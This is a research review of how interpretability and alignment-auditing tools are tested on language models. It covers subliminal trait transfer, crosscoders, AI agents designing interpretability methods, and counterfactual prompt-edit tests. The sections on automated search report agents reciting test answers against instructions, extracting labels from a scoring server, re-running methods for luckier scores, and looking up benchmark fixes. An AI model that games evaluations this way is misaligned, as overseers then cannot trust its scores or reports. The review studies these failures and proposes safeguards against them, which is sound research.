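Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, repeated the experiment on versions of Qwen and Gemma, using 10,000 training samples per student and 50 preference questions. They measured the average shift in the student's activations, as the activation difference lens does, and compared its direction with that of the shift the teacher's instruction produces. The two became closely aligned during training. For a clean student, trained as a control on numbers from a teacher with a neutral instruction, alignment stayed at about 0.1. Replacing the student's activations along the learned direction with those of the original model removed more than half of the trait. The student had therefore acquired something close to the b of the algebra from data that appeared unrelated to owls.

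If a sibling picks up a fraction c of the organism's behaviour, the comparison becomes

M − S = (1 − c) b + (t − t′)

and part of the behaviour cancels. The contaminated sibling also fails as a negative control, because a detector that correctly flagged it would appear to have raised a false alarm.

In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) measured how much subliminal learning depends on what the teacher and student have in common. They trained small models on number sequences and recorded the probability that each student named the teacher's favourite animal. Their controls were clean siblings, trained in the same way on numbers from a model without the preference. The table gives the share of students that scored higher than every control, and those students' median gain over their matched controls.

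| Teacher and student | Students above every control | Median gain, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Same Pythia model | 97% | 35.3 |
| Pythia, same initial weights, different data order | 47% | 6.0 |
| Pythia, different initial weights, same data order | 16% | 1.9 |
| Pythia, both different | 19% | 0.8 |
| Same OLMo model | 86% | 9.6 |
| OLMo, different initial weights and pretraining text | 37% | 2.5 |
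| One Pythia and one OLMo | 14% | 2.5 |

If the teacher's preference had no effect, these shares would rarely exceed 6%, so some transfer occurs even between different architectures. It is usually weak, and the medians exclude students that did not beat the controls. A sibling trained on its own organism's output is closest to the same-model rows, where the risk is greatest.

Different initial weights gave less protection against transfer when the student learned from the teacher's probabilities for every possible next token instead of from finished text. In experiments on a preference for bears, the preference transferred in 26 of 30 pairs of different models, and same-model pairs had no consistent advantage. The models were small and the traits were mostly preferences for animals. Many of the strongest Pythia results between different models came after long training that also made the students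 worse at predicting text. More complex behaviours may transfer less easily.

Removing suspicious text does not reliably prevent transfer from a teacher model. Tang and colleagues replaced the teacher's numbers with random ones that matched only their overall frequencies. This preserved 40% to 92% of the transfer in the Pythia models and 5% to 36% in OLMo. Changing the optimiser, the rule that turns errors into weight updates, may not help either. Blank and colleagues found that the transfer disappeared with plain gradient descent, but Tang and colleagues produced it with the same optimiser at a higher learning rate.

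The simplest precaution is to have the clean ancestor generate the sibling's training data. If the data has to come from a fine-tuned model, a team can use what Tang and colleagues call a placebo teacher, which is the same base model fine-tuned on documents without the trait. The team should then test the finished sibling for both the original behaviour and related ones. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) reports that students often acquire traits related to the teacher's, which a test for the teacher's own trait can miss.

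The labels on published models are also not always a reliable guide to what the models share. Tang and colleagues found that a set of PolyPythias models, released as having different initial weights, had not used different seeds for those weights, so the team had to train new models.

### References from other model families

A reference model from another family may lack the ancestor's unwanted behaviours, so comparing against it can reveal behaviours acquired in pretraining that would cancel out in a comparison with the ancestor. However, the auditor cannot simply subtract one model's activations from the other's, because the two vectors may have different lengths and their coordinates do not correspond.

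Comparing outputs avoids this problem. Perplexity differencing worked nearly as well with a reference model from another family, and Kempf and colleagues' methods need only the two models' replies. In their second method, a third model reads both sets of replies, so the same features can be used to describe both. When they compared two versions of Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, their methods showed that the newer one used more tables. A direct count confirmed this, with the share of replies containing tables rising from 0.7% to 13.9%. But this approach can only detect behaviours that appear in the text.

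To compare activations, researchers first have to learn a translation between the two models. A crosscoder does this by extending a sparse autoencoder to both at once. It describes their activations on the same text with a single list of features, each with one direction in model 1 and another in model 2. For feature i, with directions d₁ and d₂, the measure of exclusivity is

R = |d₁| / (|d₁| + |d₂|)

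A value near 1 means the feature belongs to the first model, and 0.5 means both models share it equally. The training objective rewards features that help reconstruct both models, so an ordinary crosscoder tends to represent real differences as shared features.

In *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026) countered this tendency by reserving some features for each model and preventing them from being used to reconstruct the other. They first tested the design on artificial data with 2,048 known concepts, 102 of which belonged to only one of two simulated models. It recovered more of these exclusive concepts than an ordinary crosscoder did, but generally produced more false positives. They consider this trade-off worthwhile for a safety audit, where missing a difference is worse than checking a false lead.

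Anthropic's *A “diff” tool for AI* (2026) compares Llama 3.1 8B with Qwen3 8B. One feature exclusive to Qwen represented alignment with the Chinese Communist Party, and suppressing it let Qwen discuss the Tiananmen Square massacre. Amplifying a feature exclusive to Llama increased claims of American superiority. The Qwen feature reappeared in all five runs and the Llama feature in four of five, which is reassuring because sparse autoencoder features often change between seeds.

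Nobody had implanted these behaviours for the experiment, and comparing either model with its own ancestor might not have revealed them. The disadvantage is that unrelated models differ in almost everything. Anthropic warns that one comparison can produce thousands of features exclusive to one model, that only a small fraction may matter, and that the method cannot determine whether a feature came from a deliberate training decision or from the data.

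There is also no list of true differences between Llama and Qwen to check the results against. Jiralerspong and Bricken instead trained a separate linear map between the two models and checked whether a supposedly exclusive feature had the same effect when translated into the other model. Their design did better on this check than an ordinary crosscoder, whose "exclusive" features often worked in both models. Because the design reserves features for differences in advance, it might fill them even when the two models are identical or differ only in their seed. A null test on such pairs would be useful.

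Even a comparison with a reference model from another family misses whatever the two models have in common. If both flatter their users, perhaps because both developers trained on human ratings that rewarded flattery, the flattery will look like a shared feature of language models and will not show up as a difference.

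## AI agents that develop and run interpretability methods

In the experiments described so far, people designed the tools and chose the reference models, even when an AI agent ran the audit. Researchers have begun to give agents the design work too. An agent proposes a method, writes the code, reads the score and tries something else, often more than a hundred times.

An AI agent can test many interpretability methods on the same models, which makes it much easier to end up with one that scores well for the wrong reason. Suppose the test set consists of ten organisms and ten clean siblings, and an agent tries detectors that are no better than tossing a coin. Each detector has about a 2% chance of classifying at least 15 of the 20 models correctly. If the agent tries 150 independent detectors, there is about a 96% chance that at least one will reach that score. On 20 new models, that detector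 would classify ten correctly on average.

Testing on new models would reveal a detector that had scored well by chance, but not necessarily one that relies on a consistent side effect of how the organisms were made. The agent may discover that the organisms' files are slightly larger than the siblings', or that their activations share a trace of document training, and it will keep any detector that raises the score. Human researchers can make the same mistake, but they rarely have time to try 150 detectors.

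### Circuits whose explanations are already published

An agent can also score well because it already knows the answer. In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026) gave an agent running on Claude Opus 4.1 a list of the components in a known circuit and asked it to work out what each one does. The best-known circuit, indirect object identification (IOI), is the one GPT-2 uses to complete "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". The agent could look at attention patterns, apply the logit lens, and replace a component's output with the same component's output on a different prompt to see how the model's answer changed. Claude then grouped the components by function.

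Haklay and colleagues compared the results with six published analyses of four language models. GPT-5 read the agent's explanation of each component and picked the closest match from the published descriptions of that circuit's groups. The explanation counted as correct if the component belonged to that group. The circuits had between two and seven groups, so random picks would have been right half the time for a circuit with two groups.

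The agent looked competitive with the human experts by this measure, although it did not consistently match them. A simpler system did about as well by reading a fixed set of experimental results and answering in one pass. The agent had made 6,382 tool calls, so either its extra experiments added little or the comparison could not detect what they added.

The researchers then asked Claude to describe the IOI circuit without running any experiments, and it named individual heads and their published roles. GPT-5, the judge, also recalled parts of the published result, so it might have credited an explanation with details that the agent had left out.

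The agent's ordinary work would not have revealed this. Claude did not mention that it recognised the task, and most of its explanations avoided the original paper's terminology, although the simpler system once described a head as a "name mover", the paper's term. Both systems also made mistakes on the circuit, so imperfect results are not evidence that an agent is working without prior knowledge. On other circuits, Claude did not acknowledge knowing the published findings but could often guess something close to them.

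To test how much the systems relied on memory, Haklay and colleagues corrupted the results of the IOI experiments:

noisy result = (1 − α) × real result + α × shuffled result

Accuracy hardly changed at low values of α and fell substantially above 0.7. An agent working purely from memory would have been unaffected, so both systems were using the experiments. However, the drop does not show how much memory helped when the results were intact. At high α, the data contradict the published answer, and a sensible agent may abandon a correct memory. When the data are intact, they agree with memory, so the test can't separate the effects of the two.

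A more direct test would be to shuffle the heads within each layer, so that remembering their positions no longer helps. The order of heads within a layer is arbitrary, so shuffling them doesn't change what the network computes. An agent that recalled the role of head 9 in layer 9 would then attribute that role to the wrong head. Repeating the analysis on a model trained from another seed would go further, because the heads might form in different layers. The agent would still remember which types of head to expect, so only a circuit that nobody has described would remove the advantage completely.

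Published answers can also be wrong. An earlier study described one attention head in a Pythia model as a previous-token head, but the agent's experiments did not consistently support this. Haklay and colleagues checked 150 passages of ordinary text and found that the head attended most to the previous token in only 42% of cases. Grading the agent against the published answer would have penalised it for a defensible conclusion. Model organisms largely avoid this problem, but an agent can recall a published organism as easily as a published circuit.

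### Swapping heads instead of comparing answers

Haklay and colleagues propose a score that requires no published answer. If two attention heads do the same job, exchanging their weights should hardly change the model's output. The researchers first swap the weights that determine where each head attends (KQ), then separately swap the weights that determine what information it passes on (OV). For each swap they measure the Jensen–Shannon distance D between the model's original and altered predictions, which is 0 if the predictions are identical. The distance between two heads is the average:

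distance = ½ × (D_KQ + D_OV)

A good grouping puts heads that are close together in the same group. The silhouette score measures this for each head as

s = (b − a) / max(a, b)

where a is the head's average distance to the rest of its own group and b is its average distance to the nearest other group. The score runs from −1 to 1. Across five circuits, random groupings averaged between −0.28 and −0.18, the published groupings scored between 0.02 and 0.21, and the agent's groupings averaged between −0.13 and 0.07.

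The score is a useful check on the groups, but it doesn't assess the explanations, so an agent could sort the heads perfectly and describe every group incorrectly. The score also doesn't prevent recall, since an agent that remembered the published IOI groups would receive their score of 0.21. Haklay and colleagues call the method a proof of concept and acknowledge that it leaves some of the problems unsolved.

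### Descriptions that recited the test answers

Development and held-out scores can also diverge when an agent designs a method from scratch. In *AGENTIC-IMODELS*, Singh, Tan and colleagues (2026) had coding agents design small predictors, such as regressions and decision trees, for tables of numbers. These predictors are not language models and have no hidden behaviours, so the experiment is evidence about held-out evaluation in general.

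The agents, Claude Code and Codex, repeatedly rewrote a program that fits a predictor to data and prints a description of the predictor. Each version received one score for its accuracy on 65 datasets and another for interpretability. In an interpretability test, GPT-4o read only the printed description and answered a question about the predictor, such as what it would predict for a given input or which variable matters most. Singh and colleagues wrote 200 tests, randomly assigned 43 to development, and held out the other 157. Nine runs produced 467 predictors.

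Most predictors that did well on the development tests also did well on the held-out tests. Others scored high on the development tests but substantially lower on the held-out tests, most prominently those from Codex at its highest reasoning setting. The researchers read the descriptions of these predictors and found that many contained the answers to the development tests, which the agents' instructions explicitly prohibited.

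After the researchers removed the predictors whose scores had dropped, the correlation between development and held-out scores was 0.65 across the remaining 228 predictors. Removing them inflated the correlation, because they were excluded for having two scores that disagreed. Even so, development scores accounted for only about 42% of the variation in held-out scores.

Held-out tests can detect recited answers, but not a trick that works equally well on the development tests and the held-out ones. HingeEBM, one of the best predictors, prints a short linear equation under the heading "Ridge Regression". The program fits that equation by a different technique, and the description omits a second model that can correct the predictions. Anyone who took the equation for the whole predictor would be misled, yet HingeEBM passed 71% of the held-out tests.

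Singh and colleagues regard this separation of display and prediction as a design choice, and the simplified descriptions seem useful. When four data-analysis agents were given ten of the evolved predictors, their average scores on a separate benchmark rose by between 8% and 73%. Pointing the agents to existing packages of interpretable models helped much less. However, this result is stronger evidence that the descriptions help agents analyse data than that they describe the predictors faithfully.

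### How Anthropic's agents exploited a scoring server

The agents in an Anthropic study had no access to the test labels and still found ways to exploit the score. Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, set nine agents running on Claude Opus 4.6 to work on weak-to-strong supervision, the problem of training a strong model with labels from a weaker one. They measured success by the performance gap recovered:

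PGR = (student's score − weak teacher's score) / (score with true labels − weak teacher's score)

Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning existing methods on a dataset of preferences between chat replies and reached a PGR of 0.23. The agents reached 0.97 within five days. However, the agents could submit predictions to a scoring server without limit, so the researchers acknowledge that their test set was essentially a validation set.

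The agents found several ways to raise the score on the study's datasets without solving the problem. Some trained with many random seeds, kept the model with the best score and used it to train the next one. Others extracted labels from the server by changing a single prediction and checking whether the score rose. On a task that required judging whether code was correct, they ran the code. On a similar task with maths answers, they noticed that the most common answer to a problem was often right. None of the researchers had predicted these tricks, and the agents found new ones after the researchers tried to block them.

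In one trick, the agents could partly predict whether a code solution was correct from which language model had written it. The researchers had collected solutions from several models so that no single model's style would dominate. The agents learned to group the solutions by model, then found which groups contained more correct ones. An agent searching for a detector of hidden behaviour could similarly group target models by training recipe and learn which recipes the evaluators had used for model organisms.

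The study also had separate test sets of harder or different problems, meant to check whether methods generalised. Methods that exploited patterns in the maths and code data also scored well on these sets, much as TrojAI's detectors scored well on hidden models from the same generator.

The researchers therefore ran the main search on the chat data, which was harder to exploit, and used maths and code only to test the resulting methods. They tried two methods on these new datasets, allowing only the settings to change. The best method worked on both. The other worked on maths but failed on code, probably because it relied on the strong model's untrained predictions, which were much worse for code.

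Wen and colleagues also tried one of the top methods on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production training system. It improved the score by 0.5 points, which was within the noise. They suspect that they had not elicited good enough predictions from the model, so the result is weak evidence against the method. It does show that a high score on two small models could not be relied on to predict the score on a large one.

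### Methods that worked on a hidden benchmark and larger models

*Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026), a later Anthropic study, had better results on new data and models. The researchers asked agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 to reduce ten kinds of bad behaviour in small language models, including sycophancy, deception and compliance with jailbreaks. For each behaviour, the agents tried to improve three to five benchmarks at once. They submitted trained models instead of predictions and never saw the test examples. The researchers kept a further benchmark under a separate user account, where the agents could not read it.

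For all ten behaviours, the top method on the leaderboard beat the untrained model on the hidden benchmark. If the methods had no effect and each comparison were a coin toss, this would happen about one time in a thousand. The researchers also applied a leading method for each behaviour to a model between 1.8 and 4.7 times larger, and the improvement persisted.

Some of their hidden benchmarks were more demanding than others. The one for prompt injection tested a new setting in which the model used tools, but the one for power-seeking used other games from a benchmark the agents had already optimised for. The researchers also used the hidden scores to choose which leading method to try on the larger models, which they say made the hidden benchmark a validation set for that choice. They used Petri, the automated behaviour tester, for a final test that played no part in the selection. The chosen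 methods beat the untrained models in almost all of the Petri tests.

The agents' success depended on having several benchmarks to improve on. When Chen and colleagues scored a team on only one prompt-injection benchmark, its best method closed 70.9% of the gap to a perfect score there. On two benchmarks the team had not seen, the method widened the gap by 11.9% on one and closed 2.0% of it on the other. Three other teams each worked on a single jailbreak benchmark, and their best methods had almost no average effect on the others. These teams also submitted trained models and could not see the test examples, so the variety of benchmarks made the difference.

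A monitor flagged cheating in 39 (2.4%) of the 1,601 methods the agents proposed. In 26 of these, the agent had re-run the same method hoping for a luckier score. The monitor also ran on Claude Opus 4.8, and the researchers note that the agents were not trying hard to avoid detection. The 2.4% is therefore better read as the rate of detectable cheating. None of the methods the researchers selected and reported had been flagged.

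### Safeguards for an automated search

None of these experiments involved a search for detectors of hidden behaviour, so the case for using the following safeguards in such a search relies partly on analogy.

Target models should have neutral names, because an agent can infer what to look for from a folder called "flattery_v2". Similarly, shuffling the attention heads of a well-known circuit can make it harder for the agent to identify them from memory. The studies above did not measure how much informative names raise a score, but neutral names take almost no effort to use.

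Evaluators should also remove training logs, dates, adapter settings and anything else that reveals how they made a model. Coding benchmarks provide evidence for this, since the repository's history or the internet may contain the solution. Jain's *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains* reports an audit by the coding-tool company Cursor, which found that Claude Opus 4.8 had looked up 63% of its successful fixes on one benchmark. Scores dropped sharply when Cursor sealed the history and restricted internet access. Evaluators can also log what an agent reads and changes, as Atinafu and Cohen (2026) do in a benchmark that measures tampering with the scoring code and access to held-out data. But removing metadata does not remove cues from the models themselves. Wen and colleagues' agents could group code by author without the authors' names.

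Wen and colleagues directly tried only one safeguard on this list, limiting the number of scored submissions. The agents stopped exploiting the score when they were allowed about ten submissions across hundreds of hours of work, but under any limit the researchers considered practical, they rationed their submissions and used the same tricks.

Even ten submissions may be too many for a small set of models. With 20 targets, an agent could submit one set of verdicts, then change a single verdict each time and see whether the score rose or fell, so ten submissions would reveal nine of the 20 labels. The evaluators could instead require a finished detector, as TrojAI did, and run it on models the agent can't access. They could also report only whether the detector passed a fixed threshold, which reveals less than an exact score.

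The final test needs organisms with new behaviours and training recipes, preferably made after the search has ended so that neither the agent nor the judge can recall them. There is good evidence that testing on new material catches errors. Held-out tests exposed the recited answers in Singh and colleagues' experiment, and new datasets exposed a problem with one of Wen and colleagues' methods. The evaluators should name the method before they test it, so that the final test does not become another round of selection.

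The results of Chen and colleagues also suggest using organisms trained in different ways during the search. An agent that has to succeed on organisms trained with documents, transcripts and preference pairs can't rely on a trace that only one kind of training leaves. The geometric mean of the scores on each group is a suitable overall score, because an interpretability method that fails completely on one group then scores zero.

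Clean targets belong in both the search and the final test. TrojAI showed that this is practical on a large scale, whereas AuditBench has no clean targets. The agent should know that some targets are clean but not how many, since otherwise it could rank the models by suspicion and flag the expected number. A simple score is

√(share of organisms flagged × share of clean siblings cleared)

An agent that flags every model scores zero. A detector that flags all ten organisms and eight of ten siblings scores 0.45, slightly below the 0.5 expected in the long run from tossing a coin for each model.

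Clean siblings used in the search also count as development models, so the final test needs fresh ones, trained with the same new recipes as the fresh model organisms.

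## Testing the same tools on behaviours nobody implanted

Testing a tool on fresh organisms with new behaviours and training recipes, and on their clean siblings, may still not show how it performs on an ordinary model. Researchers deliberately train the behaviours in these tests into models, whereas the behaviours that worry developers usually arise by accident. Szablewski and colleagues write that their results cast "substantial doubt" on current organisms as stand-ins for such cases. Wang and colleagues point out that the published account of Anthropic's auditing-game organism reports how often it shows its behaviour, but not whether its knowledge, chat ability, reasoning and activations still resemble a normal model's.

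Natural behaviours don't come with a known answer. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would This Change Your Answer?*, get round this by asking whether a particular change to the prompt would make a behaviour they have already observed more or less common. They can find the answer by making the change.

### How CHIVE finds a behaviour and tests its causes

The CHIVE pipeline (Counterfactual Hypothesis Investigation Via Edits) starts from about 4,700 prompts, most of them from real chatbot conversations. The target model answers each prompt 30 times, and Claude Opus 4.6 rates how unexpected its behaviour is on a scale from 1 to 5. The pipeline keeps a behaviour if it scores at least 3 and occurs in at least 30% of the answers. Opus also writes a yes-or-no question for detecting the behaviour in a single answer. This question stays fixed, so the investigator can't redefine the behaviour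 after seeing the results.

An agent then looks for the cause. It edits the prompt, collects 30 new answers, and has another model apply the fixed question to each. The edit's measured effect is the change in how often the behaviour occurs. After 10 to 15 such experiments, the agent writes an explanation, and a judge scores how well the experiments support it.

Karvonen and colleagues use only the measured effects as known answers, because many of these explanations are probably incomplete or partly wrong. They count the claim that an edit matters as true if the edit moved the rate by at least 50 percentage points and as false if it moved the rate by at most 15, leaving out the cases in between. With 30 answers per prompt, the difference between two rates has a standard error of at most 13 points, so a change of 50 points is very unlikely to be due to chance.

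The false claims are plausible because each comes from an edit the investigator thought worth testing. They make up 47% of the final set for the main target model, Gemma 3 27B, so a predictor that always expects an effect would be right only about half the time.

### A mistake about random numbers

In one prompt, Gemma had to explain a 50-line animation script. The script has a function, randomNum(max, min), that multiplies a random fraction by max, rounds down and adds min. With max = 10 and min = 2, it returns whole numbers from 2 to 11. Gemma gave the range as 2 to 9, and it made this kind of mistake in 26 of 30 answers, even though it described the individual steps correctly.

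The investigator suspected that the names "max" and "min" were misleading Gemma, and tested this idea alongside several others.

| Change to the prompt | Answers with the mistake |
|---|---|
| None | 87% |
| Rename the inputs "upper" and "lower" | 57% |
| Rename them "range" and "offset" | 20% |
| Rename them "multiplier" and "offset" | 10% |
| Rename them "a" and "b" | 3% |
| Show the function without the rest of the script | 93% |
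| Add a comment explaining what each input does | 73% |
| Ask Gemma to find bugs | 43% |

The more strongly the names suggest an upper and a lower limit, the more often Gemma makes the mistake. The rest of the script has no visible influence. The researchers' thresholds therefore count it as true that renaming the inputs to a and b matters, and as false that removing the rest of the script does. The request to find bugs changed the rate by about 43 points, which is between the thresholds, so it yields no claim.

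### Three tools against a reader of transcripts

To test interpretability tools, the researchers gave Claude Opus 4.8 a transcript and a claim, and asked it to estimate the probability that the claim was true. In the baseline condition, Opus had nothing else. In the other conditions, it could also use one tool up to five times to read the target model's activations. It could not steer the target or edit the prompt, because that would be running the experiment whose result it was supposed to predict.

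Two of the tools were activation oracles and sparse autoencoders. The other was the natural-language autoencoder (NLA), which Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, built from two language models. One model turns an activation vector h into a written description, and the other turns the description back into a vector. Training reduces the error

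‖h − vector rebuilt from the description‖²

so the description has to preserve much of what the activation contains. Its individual statements needn't be true, however. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that NLAs often get the theme of a text right while inventing details.

Karvonen and colleagues chose these tools because all three had helped auditors with model organisms. For example, Anthropic's *Activation Oracles* reports the best results to date on three of four auditing tasks. However, none of the tools helped on the 1,294 claims about Gemma. The researchers repeated the test with two other predictors, and the table gives the AUROC for all three predictors.

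| Predictor has | Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transcript only | 0.814 | 0.819 | 0.793 |
| Activation oracle | 0.810 | 0.810 | 0.784 |
| Natural-language autoencoder | 0.808 | 0.812 | 0.654 |
| Sparse autoencoder | 0.812 | 0.809 | 0.746 |

Gemini did substantially worse with two of the tools. For Opus, the researchers also varied the number of tool calls and how much text each call could cover. The difference from the baseline ranged from −0.012 to +0.004, and every 95% confidence interval included zero. An AUROC of 0.81 on this many claims has a margin of error of about 0.02, and comparing predictors on the same claims narrows it. So the experiment would probably have detected an improvement of 0.03 but could have missed one of 0.01.

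The tools also didn't help with a second target, Qwen3-8B, or when the researchers restored the claims they had filtered out for having vague causes or unreliable edits. The researchers had Claude Fable 5 spend a night searching for better prompts and settings for each tool, without success. But the claims all concern two fairly small models.

### Why the tools did not help

The NLA's descriptions usually mentioned both the edited feature and the behaviour, but both were already in the transcript given to the predictor. The missing information was whether the feature caused the behaviour. Among 479 claims where the edit did change the behaviour, a judge found only three for which any description stated this causal link. Vaguer clues were more common, appearing for 47% of these claims and 30% of the false ones, but adding them to the transcript-only prediction raised the AUROC by just 0.001.

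The tools did affect the predictor's verdicts. With the NLA, it changed its verdict on 16% of the true claims and 10% of the false ones, and more than four fifths of these changes were towards "no effect". Its accuracy fell from 73% to 63% on true claims and rose from 74% to 81% on false ones, so the gains and losses roughly cancelled out.

In one of the losses, a user asked what kinds of goals streamers set, and Gemma looked up a channel called "xqc" that the user hadn't mentioned. Gemma had copied the name from the default setting of an unrelated function. The NLA's descriptions were about famous streamers, and xQc is one, so the predictor concluded that changing the default would make no difference. Without the NLA, the predictor had correctly identified that the name appeared only in that default setting.

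### Does this contradict the successes on organisms?

Results from AuditBench and CHIVE can't be compared directly because the tasks differ. An AuditBench agent doesn't know what the behaviour is, so a tool can help by suggesting it. A CHIVE claim already names the behaviour and a possible cause, so a tool that only suggests the behaviour adds nothing, just as reporting "submarines" wouldn't help an auditor who already knew about the submarine quirk.

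Karvonen and colleagues argue that the origin of the behaviour also matters. Narrow fine-tuning often activates a concept that appears nowhere in the prompt, and an auditor can find many implanted quirks by looking for such concepts. In their natural examples, the cause is in the prompt, such as a pair of misleading names, so no active concept looks out of place. Their argument fits the evidence that fine-tuning leaves readable traces even on unrelated text.

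But their experiment changed both the task and the origin of the behaviour, so it can't separate the two explanations. Researchers could separate them by asking CHIVE's questions about model organisms. If the tools helped predict the effects of edits on implanted quirks but not on natural behaviours, the origin would matter. If they failed on both, the task would be the better explanation.

The tools may also just be immature. *Current activation oracles are hard to use* reports negative results from separate experiments, but attributes them to how developers train the oracles rather than to a basic limit. Karvonen and colleagues, however, leave open the possibility that activations don't contain the causal relationship, in which case a tool would have to examine the weights or circuits.

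A reader commenting on the forum version, *Evaluating Explanations of LLM Behavior In The Wild with Counterfactual Experiments*, suggests another reason, which is that many of these behaviours may be simple correlations learned from training data, with little processing for a tool to detect. For example, Qwen3-8B chose the cartoon *Phineas and Ferb* from a list of 14 shows in all 30 answers when it was listed first, but in only four when it was listed last. This may be because lists in the training data tend to start with the best show.

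In the same discussion, Samuel Marks, who supervised the project, calls the test fair and says the result made him less confident in the tools. He also says he expected them to be most useful elsewhere, in cases where experiments on prompts are difficult, such as a model that behaves well only because it has recognised a safety test. To check this by editing the prompt, researchers would have to write a scenario realistic enough to fool the model. CHIVE excludes such cases because it keeps only behaviours that a prompt edit can switch on or off.

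That is a reasonable defence of the tools, but it depends on the tools succeeding where nobody can easily check the answer. The CHIVE result is fairly strong evidence against assuming that a tool which finds implanted quirks can also explain natural behaviour. It is much weaker evidence about whether the tool can reveal a natural behaviour nobody has noticed.

### Organism-tested methods in production audits

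Sheshadri and colleagues say that methods developed during Anthropic's auditing game informed later audits of production models, but they don't say which methods or what auditors found with them. Anthropic's system cards, the reports that accompany its new models, confirm that it uses such tools. The *Claude Sonnet 4.5 system card* lists alignment tests based on interpretability, and Anthropic tried activation oracles and sparse autoencoder features while assessing Claude Opus 4.6. This is evidence that the company finds the tools worth using, but it doesn't show how often they succeed.

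The evidence is clearer for methods that rely on conversation. *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (2025) describes agents that Anthropic tested on model organisms and then used on Claude 4. One agent, which holds hundreds of probing conversations at once, found that two copies of Claude Opus 4 often begin to express spiritual bliss if they talk to each other for long enough, a behaviour nobody had implanted. Another agent, which also had interpretability tools, solved the auditing game in 13% of single runs and 42% of the time when findings from many runs were combined. According to a second-hand account, Maxim AI's *When AI Snitches*, that agent missed the subtler behaviours of production models, such as blackmail.

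In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) tested Anthropic's production audit on both model organisms and clean models. A human auditor, working with an automated one, blindly examined three models trained to sabotage Anthropic's work and two benign models. One benign model was the common ancestor, and the other was a loosely matched sibling trained on documents about Claude's constitution. The human auditor classified all five correctly. Random guessing would do this about 3% of the time, or 10% if the auditor knew that there were three saboteurs. On its own, the automated auditor flagged only one saboteur, and the human found the others by reading the most suspicious transcripts. This audit also relied on conversations rather than activations, and the saboteurs were not trained to conceal themselves.

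Of the activation-reading tools, the NLA has the best-documented record in practice. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave one to an agent auditing the auditing-game organism, and the agent could identify the root cause without access to the training data. A sparse autoencoder did not reliably help. However, the researchers had initialized the NLA from a copy of the organism, so its weights already contained information about reward-model errors from the organism's training. They also chose a layer where earlier work on the same organism had found a relevant feature, and NLAs trained on a later layer did not reveal the root cause. Applying the same NLA to a clean sibling's activations would show whether it produces text about reward-model errors regardless of its input.

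The NLA also succeeded on a behaviour that nobody had planted as a test. Early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian or another language. The NLA's descriptions mentioned the right language well before the model used it, and rarely mentioned other foreign languages. The researchers suspected that somebody had translated training prompts into English but left the replies untranslated, and they later confirmed this by finding such data.

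Karvonen and colleagues then checked whether the NLA had been needed to identify the cause of the language switching. They described the behaviour to two older Claude models without mentioning the cause and asked for five guesses per attempt. The right cause was among the first three guesses in all ten attempts by Opus 4.1 and six of ten by Opus 4.5. The comparison may slightly understate the NLA's usefulness, because the researchers already knew the cause when they wrote the description. Still, the result suggests that an auditor could have reached the hypothesis without reading activations.

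Karvonen and colleagues note that most case studies in system cards don't compare the tool with someone who reads only the transcript, so it is usually unclear how much the tool added. They recommend stating which findings were visible in the transcript and which came only from the tool. They would treat causal claims based on tool outputs as only suggestive until tools do better on tests like theirs.
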